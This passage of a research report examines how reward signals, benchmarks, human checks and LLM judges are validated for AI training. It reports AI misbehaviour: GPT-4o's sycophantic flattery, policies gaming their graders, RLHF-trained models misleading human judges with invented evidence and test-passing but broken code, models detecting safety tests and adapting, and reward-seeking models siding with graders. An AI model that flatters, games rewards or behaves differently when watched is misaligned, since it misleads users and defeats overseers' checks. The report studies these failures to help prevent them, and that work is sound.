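Blinding was incomplete. The maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed tests, which may have made them more lenient. They may also have recognized some of the human patches.

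The maintainers also gave reasons for each rejection. Some patches only had poor style or ignored a project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem, and the tests should have caught these failures. A developer could address the style complaints with better instructions, but the other failures mean that training on these tests would reward some code that does not work.

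METR concluded that people should not read a benchmark score as the share of real issues an agent can resolve. It also stressed that the agents had only one attempt, with no feedback. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do much better.

METR has since extended human scoring to work that tests cannot grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

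Another response is to build the maintainers' standards into the grader. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down what would make them reject a change. Cognition says each task took more than 40 hours.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that found the opposite fault in the same benchmark. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

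They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests failed any solution that lacked a function called "get_annotation," which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason a model fails. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed. That estimate was probably too low, because the audit found about 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% or so of all 500 are faulty.

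When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems to remove unfair ones, but some remained. Later reviewers had an advantage because they could concentrate on problems that a strong model kept failing. Reviewers can notice that a test is too strict much more easily when they have a plausible solution that it rejects.

Partly because of this audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It also had evidence that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training.

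OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own opinion before seeing the automatic analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%.

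The engineers named overly weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents' review. Weak tests are the more dangerous fault in a reward signal because they let incomplete work score well. The engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so the audit could have missed faults in the other 445. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

### The testers who thought something was off

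Human judgment has no effect if decision-makers give it no weight. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the sycophantic update came to be released. Before a release, experienced staff spend time talking to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks." Some of them said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which tested for sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of these results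 and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was not fully independent of the training, because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added a reward signal based on these ratings, which OpenAI thinks can favor agreeable answers. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on both the reward signal and the test. The testers had a different basis for judging the model because they knew OpenAI's written guidelines for its behavior, which discourage sycophancy.

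Their objection was also easy to overrule because they couldn't name a specific fault, and no rule allowed them to stop a release over unease alone. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

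OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight a vague objection deserves. The company could find out by recording each tester's verdict before every release and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

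## Whether passing the checks predicts good results after training

A reward model's score on a check is itself a proxy for the quality of the policy it will produce in training. Training a policy with every candidate reward model would cost too much, so developers rely on checks they can run beforehand. Researchers can validate a check by training policies with several reward models and seeing whether the reward models that did better on the check produced better policies.

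Most of these studies test accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a reward model scores the better answer highest. Researchers can use human votes or an answer key to determine which answer is better, but many use a second reward model, the "gold" model, in place of the true goal. This makes experiments cheap, but they then measure how well one reward model imitates another.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Scoring the better answer 0.01 points higher counts the same as scoring it ten points higher, and every mistake counts equally, no matter how rarely the policy would write the answers involved.

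### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-n sampling is a mild way to optimize against a reward model. The policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Malik and colleagues had one policy write 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets, then used each of 113 reward models to select an answer. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with average performance on the seven sets.

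The correlation is strong, but the check closely resembles the task the reward models were then used for. In RewardBench 2, a reward model mostly picks one answer out of four, and in best-of-16 it picks one out of 16. Some of the 113 reward models were variants that the researchers trained themselves, so the correlation might be lower among unrelated models.

### Using the reward model to train a policy

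Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran the most direct test with people. They used nine popular reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored these answers, and its copy trained on pairs of the highest-scoring answer and a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely without generating new answers during training.

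The nine policies then competed on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. After 12,190 votes, the best policy had a rating of 1216 and the worst 1172, so users would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time. The untrained model had a rating of 1178, so four of the nine reward models, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, had brought no improvement.

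Accuracy on an earlier set of Arena votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. Frick and colleagues also tested how well each reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots, but this had almost no relationship with the ratings. A reward model can apparently rank whole systems well and still be poor at comparing individual answers, as Gehrmann warned about text-quality metrics. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the ratings better than its average score did, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

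The 0.77 correlation is probably too high. Frick and colleagues compared many combinations of metric and subject, so the highest correlation is partly due to luck. The check and the outcome were also both measured by Arena users' votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for style, the correlations with human-vote metrics fell slightly, while those with answer-key metrics did not.

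For *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues made ten reward models by deliberately reversing different shares of the labels in one training set, then used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. A proxy's accuracy correlated at 0.75 with how much of the possible improvement it achieved under best-of-n sampling, and at 0.64 under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because reward models with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. Their design may also overstate how well accuracy predicts results, since reversed labels are random errors and a policy can exploit a consistent bias more easily.

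Wen and colleagues also tested which comparisons best predict results after training. Taking the test answers from the policy that would be optimized did not consistently help, and the quality of the answers mattered more. For PPO, the most useful pairs compared one of the best answers with a middling one, while for best-of-n sampling they compared a middling answer with a poor one. They suggest this is because PPO optimizes harder and so moves the policy toward high-scoring answers. A developer planning to use reinforcement learning should therefore include many pairs in which both answers are fairly good.

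Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that averaged about 60. The benchmark scores could be used to roughly identify poor reward models, but not to rank the decent ones.

The exceptions were reward models that had started from a different language model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts. They led to much worse results, even when their benchmark scores were among the highest. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own starting model with a top reward model's recipe instead of using the top model itself.

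A check seems to predict results better when it tests what the policy will have to do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark covering ten cultures and trained policies with 17 reward models. The reward models' scores on this benchmark explained over 60% of the variation in how well the policies did on cultural tasks, while their scores on a translated version of the general RewardBench explained less than 10%. GPT-4o helped write the benchmark's prompts and also graded two of the three outcome tests, so some of the agreement between benchmark scores and outcomes may come from GPT-4o's preferences.

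Accuracy was a weaker predictor in a study that tried to keep many reward models comparable. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each, chosen for their wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an industry report, also found that a higher RewardBench score did not always mean a better policy, although training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model gave better results than training with smaller ones. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers.

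### Right verdicts with bad reasons

Some reward models generate written reasoning before choosing an answer. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They trained the same policy with each. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

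RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differed in how often they gave sound reasons for correct verdicts. In one example of an unsound reason, someone's presentation had gone badly, and a reward model correctly preferred the sympathetic reply, but only because that reply used bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each stated reason with a reference explanation. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B gave the right verdict 74.7% of the time, but 59.0% of those verdicts had unsound reasons. When a right verdict counted only if its reason was sound, RRM-32B scored 30.6% and Qwen3-14B scored 44.5%.

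Across the reward models used for training, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.366 with the policies' later performance, and the stricter score correlated at 0.947. Results on the other two benchmarks were similar.

These correlations appear to rest on seven reward models, and the case for checking reasons depends heavily on one of them, RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed. Without RRM-32B, the published figures for the other six give a correlation of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. RRM-32B should still be included, because a policy's collapse is what a developer wants to predict.

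Lai and colleagues had trained two of the seven reward models to give reasons like the reference ones, so the comparison was not independent of their proposed method. Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference reasons and judged the matches, which may favor reward models that reason as it does.

### How much a handful of reward models can show

Each reward model counts as only one data point, no matter how many answers it scores. The table gives rough 95% intervals for the main correlations, which assume that the reward models are a random sample.

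| Check | Optimization | Reward models | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Cultural benchmark | reinforcement learning | 17 | at least 0.77 | 0.47 to 0.91 |
| Accuracy on Arena votes | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Right verdict and sound reason | reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

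The intervals for accuracy on Arena votes and on HelpSteer3 overlap so much that the two studies may not disagree. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 also varied too little among the seven reward models, from 72.9% to 76.3%, to predict much about results after training.

Researchers do not always account for having tested only a few reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can judge what suits an individual user. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark scores and later results was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, yet Ma and colleagues describe the benchmark as highly predictive. They support their rankings with narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but those intervals reflect the large number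 of questions and don't account for the small number of reward models.

### Accurate graders that teach slowly

Accuracy would be an incomplete check for reinforcement learning even with thousands of reward models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy can learn extremely slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model if the model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write.

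Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of four answers, and two graders score them from 0 to 1. Both graders give 0 to gibberish, which the policy never writes.

| Answer | True quality | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Grader A ranks all six pairs of answers correctly, while grader B gets one wrong. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each answer becomes more or less likely in proportion to the gap between its score and the policy's average score. Grader A's score for the best answer is only 0.015 above that average. Grader B's scores are much more spread out, so training with it initially raises true quality about 20 times as fast.

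Grader B's advantage is temporary, since a policy trained on it for long enough would settle on answer 3. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so grader A would be better from the start. This is one reason to expect accuracy to predict best-of-n results better than it predicts training results.

Razin and colleagues measure the spread by reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own outputs for the same prompt. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1 / (variance)<sup>1/3</sup>. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, this minimum time is ten times longer.

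They tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. They built a sixth with the same ranking as the gold model but with scores closer together, so that it would be accurate but the policy would improve slowly. After one round of training, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold score, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy is largely due to the sixth reward model, and they note that accuracy is not always negatively related to improvement.

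Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give widely different scores to one policy's typical answers but nearly the same score to all of another's, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. This could partly explain why Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models did badly.

Developers can measure reward variance before training, without human labels, by having the policy answer each prompt several times and scoring the answers. To compare reward models, they first need to put the scores on a common scale, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. High variance is not enough by itself. In another of Razin and colleagues' experiments, training against the reward model with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and true quality did not rise to match.

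### Mistakes that matter and mistakes that do not

Shang and colleagues explain why counting every mistake equally is misleading. If a reward model overrates a bad answer but still scores it below the policy's average, training will usually make that answer less likely, so the mistake lowers the reward model's accuracy but does little harm.

Some errors in a reward model help training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1, and the policy starts out giving the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Training on these correct values makes the policy concentrate on the mediocre answer, and it can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moves directly toward the best one.

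Shang and colleagues therefore changed the accuracy measure to ignore mistakes in which every wrong answer scored below the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations were still below 0.4.

They also prove that if two reward models differ only on outputs the policy almost never writes, the policies they produce stay close together over a limited period of training, so a rare error in a reward model is not necessarily dangerous. The guarantee requires the total probability of those outputs to stay below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The policy in the theorem is also much simpler than a real language model.

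### One bad output in ten thousand

Rare errors become dangerous when selection is strong enough to find them. Suppose that one in every 10,000 of a policy's outputs is bad but gets the highest score of all. A developer who tests 1,000 random outputs will miss the flaw with probability

0.9999<sup>1,000</sup> = 0.905

or about 90% of the time. If the developer then draws 60,000 outputs for one prompt and keeps the top-scoring one, the bad output wins whenever it appears at least once. The probability of that is 1 − 0.9999<sup>60,000</sup>, which is more than 99%. The reward model would have looked nearly perfect on the test, and selecting hard for its score would almost always give a bad result.

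The amount of optimization here is smaller than it sounds. Researchers measure how far a policy has moved by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, which is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling, as long as no two outputs tie, the formula is

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. It follows from how selection changes each output's probability. If an output scores higher than a share u of all outputs, best-of-n sampling multiplies its probability by n × u<sup>n−1</sup>. The top outputs become up to n times as likely, and the rest soon become very rare.

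| n | Divergence | Chance that the bad output wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.04% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.16% |
| 60 | 3.11 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.8% |

These figures suggest an extra check, which is to optimize a little and read the winning outputs. A person who reads 1,000 random outputs will see 0.1 bad ones on average. If they instead read the best-of-60 winners for 1,000 prompts, they will see about six, and the chance of seeing at least one is again above 99%. This takes more computation but no more reading time. The calculation assumes that the flaw is about equally common on every prompt. If it occurred on only one prompt in 5,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts would probably miss it whatever the value of n.

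A best-of-n trial can imitate only fairly mild training. Divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, so reaching a divergence of 20 would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself and can keep increasing the divergence. Best-of-n sampling also cannot find anything the untrained policy never writes, such as exploits a policy might discover later in training by modeling its grader.

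Two optimization methods can also have different effects at the same divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the policy and to over-optimize it. The relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods, so a developer using a best-of-n trial to predict the effects of training should match the two by proxy score instead of divergence.

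### Why low error does not guarantee a good policy

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that for any fixed level of average error, however low, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one.

A reward model can have a low average error and still lead to bad results after training if the data rarely include the behavior of some bad policy. Errors about that behavior then barely raise the average. Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1, and a reward model scores every output correctly except one in 10,000. That output is worth 0, but the model gives it a 1, the highest score of any output. The model's average error is only 0.0001, but a policy that always gives the top-scoring output has a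 true quality of 0.

This worst-case result shows that such a reward model could exist, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Fluri and colleagues also prove that the problem can persist even with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

A guarantee returns if the data cover every possible behavior and the error is low enough. In the simple case of choosing one output, the argument is short. If every output makes up at least a share m of the data, and the average error is ε, then

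regret ≤ ε / m

because a large error on any output would have raised the average. The trouble is the size of m. With 10,000 equally common outputs, limiting regret to 0.1 requires an average error of no more than 0.00001. For a language model, even two-token answers number in the billions, so no realistic test could reach the required error.

Limiting the optimization is more practical. If the proxy's average error on the policy's own outputs is ε, choosing the best of n samples by proxy instead of by true quality lowers true quality by at most n × ε on average, because the loss on any prompt cannot exceed the total error on the n candidates. An average error of 0.0001 therefore limits the average loss to 0.0016 for best-of-16 but guarantees nothing for best-of-60,000. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee also depends on limiting the optimization.

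### The rise and fall of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gave the classic description of what happens between mild and heavy optimization. Its experiments used a gold reward model to label the data for smaller proxies, then optimized against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the divergence, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

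best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how fast true quality improves at first, and β how quickly over-optimization erodes the gains. Suppose two invented reward models both have an α of 1, but the first has a β of 0.2 and the second a β of 0.1. Under best-of-4 sampling, they improve true quality by 0.67 and 0.73, and a small study could easily miss that difference. With more optimization, the first model's gain peaks at 1.25, at a divergence of about 6, and the second's peaks at 2.5, at a divergence of 25. A check that resembles mild optimization mostly measures α, so it may reveal little about where true quality starts to decline.

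In the same experiments, a penalty on divergence did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. Larger policies started out better and gained less from optimization, but they over-optimized about as much as smaller ones.

Later researchers found the same rise and fall in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic formula. A correction for answer length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

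In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a new law that also accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results when they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It could help a developer decide how much data to collect before optimizing harder. But as in the original experiments, the gold score came from a reward model rather than people.

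The decline does not always happen. When Wen and colleagues used the reward model with no reversed labels as the gold standard, best-of-n sampling against the other nine hardly lowered the gold score. When they used the one with 15% of its labels reversed, the score fell for nearly every proxy. Some of these proxies had similar accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have predicted which ones would lead to a decline.

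Which of two reward models is better can also depend on when training stops. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a specially trained judge reached a peak rating of 803. By step 460 its rating had fallen to 501, slightly below the 542 of a policy trained with an untrained version of the same judge. A developer who stopped at the peak would have done much better with the specially trained judge. The proxy score often keeps rising after true quality has started to fall, so finding the peak requires assessing the policy during training with human raters or another measure that isn't used to train it.

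## How far the methods carry over to reward signals for advanced AI

Campbell and Fiske designed their checks for tests of people, who change slowly and whose behavior other people can usually judge. A policy can change a great deal within one training run, and it may learn to produce work that its developers can't assess. How far developers can rely on the checks then depends on four assumptions:

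1. The outputs they check now resemble the outputs the proxy will score later.
2. Their methods of measurement make different mistakes.
3. Somebody can tell a good output from a bad one.
4. The policy behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

### Outputs that do not exist yet

A sample from the untrained policy cannot include behavior the policy learns later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using a reward model fitted to people's choices between short video clips. They normally collected new comparisons throughout training. When they used only comparisons from the start, the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, for example, the agent could learn to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

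Developers can repeat the checks during training, using the current policy's outputs. Suppose a developer compares the proxy with human judges on 400 new pairs at each of ten checkpoints (saved copies of the policy). If agreement is around 75%, each result has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two results has a standard error of √2 × 2.2 = 3.1 points, so a fall of less than about six points could be chance. If the developer ran ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. The threshold for stopping training should therefore be stricter than for a single check.

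At the JudgmentBench lawyers' rates, ten such checks would cost about $77,000, which is small compared with the cost of a large training run. Time may be a bigger constraint than money, because judging the output of an agent that works for days would take far longer than comparing two legal answers.

Developers also want to know which reward signal to recheck. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If a policy were becoming overconfident, for example, a developer could use measurements like these to look for the part of training responsible. But each check describes the policy only at one checkpoint, and the rare errors that lead to high regret can appear before the next one.

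### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another, on the theory that models from different companies will have different faults. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose their wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

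Shared errors make a convergence check look better and mean less. In this invented example, two LLM judges each pick the better of two answers 85% of the time:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges are wrong | 2.25% | 8% |
| The judges agree | 74.5% | 86% |
| Share of their agreed verdicts that are wrong | 3% | 9% |

A developer who looked only at agreement would prefer the second pair of judges, although their agreed verdicts are wrong three times as often.

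Adding judges doesn't help much. If n judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors correlate at r, their average is about as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges. The errors in the second column correlate at about 0.45, so nine judges like these would be about as informative as two independent ones, and adding more would never raise that number above 2.2.

A judge can also share errors with the policy it grades, which is worse for training because the policy loses no reward for a mistake that both make. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap. LLM judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. The overlap was also greater among more capable models.

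Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found evidence that LLM judges may favor their own answers because they recognize them (*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, 2024). They trained language models to become better or worse at recognizing their own writing, and the better a model was at this, the more it favored its own answers. Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer may therefore not be enough to blind an LLM judge.

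Goel and colleagues also report, more encouragingly, that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improves more when their knowledge differs. The weaker model's errors matter less if the stronger model wouldn't make them.

Developers can avoid many of a judge's errors by running the output as a program or by examining the policy's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) that detect it. A probe is much closer to a second method in Campbell and Fiske's sense than another LLM judge would be, because a shared scoring format can itself make results agree. But probes are usually trained on labeled examples, so they can reproduce the labelers' mistakes, including any biases that human raters share.

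### Outputs that nobody can judge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores the third assumption with a thought experiment. An AI system operates a vault to protect a diamond, and people watch the diamond through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. The people watching would notice nothing wrong, even though the system could have predicted all of this.

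To find out what information the system has, developers train a second component, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They reward it for matching people's answers. Two very different reporters would earn the same reward. A "direct translator" answers according to what the system's internal state represents. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the camera footage and gives that as its answer.

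| Event | Truth | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | present | present | present | present |
| The camera shows a theft | gone | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief fakes the camera image | gone | present | gone | present |

In the first two cases, the label is correct and both reporters' answers match it. In the third, their answers differ, but the label is wrong, so training on it would favor the human simulator. Items that people label correctly can't be used to tell the two reporters apart.

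Test writers can separate correctness from polish by writing a polished answer that they know is wrong. Separating truth from what people would believe would require an item that misleads everyone, including its writer. Developers could stage some thefts and label them correctly, which would expose a reporter that simulates someone watching the camera. But a reporter that simulates a better-informed person, with access to the developers' records, would pass those cases too and fail only on thefts that nobody had understood.

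One objection is that ordinary training might produce the direct translator anyway. A human simulator has to model a person's reasoning as well as the vault, so it might be more complicated, and a penalty for complexity would then discourage it. Christiano and colleagues considered several such ideas and found a counterexample to each. For example, if the system's concepts are very unlike ours, translating them could be harder than imitating a person. They were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so their counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely this is.

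Training can make a model's outputs harder to judge even when someone knows the correct answer. Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained language models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct. Training made people more likely to accept the models' outputs, although the outputs were correct no more often than before. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading comprehension and 18.3 for programming.

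Although nobody had set out to train deceptive models, the models learned to defend wrong answers on the reading task with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, they learned to write harder-to-read code that passed the tests people thought of but failed on other inputs. Probing had worked on models that researchers deliberately made deceptive, but it did not reliably detect these errors. This is a reason for caution about internal monitors, although Goodfire's newer probes target a different behavior.

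The models in that experiment were small by current standards and the judges were short of time, so the figures do not describe current systems. The experiment still illustrates an important problem with held-out human judgment. A developer who measured the judges' accuracy before training would have overestimated how well they could judge the policy afterwards.

### Helping people to judge

AI assistance may let people judge outputs they couldn't judge alone. Researchers test this by giving non-experts the assistance and comparing their verdicts with those of experts or an answer key. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a very simple form of this, letting people discuss difficult questions with an unreliable chatbot. These people did substantially better than people without the chatbot, and better than the chatbot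 alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models that could read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who couldn't read the story picked one. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for language models acting as judges.

Optimizing the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which seems to contradict Wen and Zhong's result. The results probably differ because each debater had an opponent with access to the same story. An invented quotation is less persuasive when an opponent has a reason to point it out. This protection depends on the opponent noticing the error, so it would be weaker if both debaters tended to miss the same errors.

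The form of AI assistance also affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when they saw its verdicts, explanations and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. If people simply adopt an assistant's verdict, their judgments don't provide a second method of checking, even if the developer carefully keeps those judgments separate from the training data.

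All three experiments used questions with known answers, because the judges could not be scored without them. The results show that assistance can help non-experts with problems that experts can solve. Concluding that it would also help experts with problems that no person can solve is an extrapolation, though it becomes more reasonable if the benefit holds up as the gap between judge and expert widens.

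### A policy that aims at its grader

A fixed reward model scores an answer the same way whether a developer is checking the model or training with it. Policies are less predictable because they may act differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognize one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

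Recognizing a test matters if it changes a policy's behavior, as it can when training has taught the policy to aim at whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking policy behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions. The two can be told apart only when the grader appears to reward something other than what the developers want.

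The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to change a model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behavior changed. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was unreliable because a model might disbelieve it or treat it as a test. In one trial, a model decided that a stated grader preference was a trap and chose the opposite. They therefore trained the beliefs into the model:

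1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one coding style and some other party prefers the opposite style. The other party might be users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
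4. They give both copies the same tasks and count how often each one uses the first style.

The measure is then

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the other party prefers it

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. Early trials gave models the preferences of only one party, which made their behavior hard to interpret. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Its behavior would have looked like obedience to European law. To rule this out, the test uses two parties whose preferences conflict.

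Højmark and colleagues validated the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, which started from a model that already favored the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it suggests that changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its absolute size.

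They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward hack. On one style choice, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

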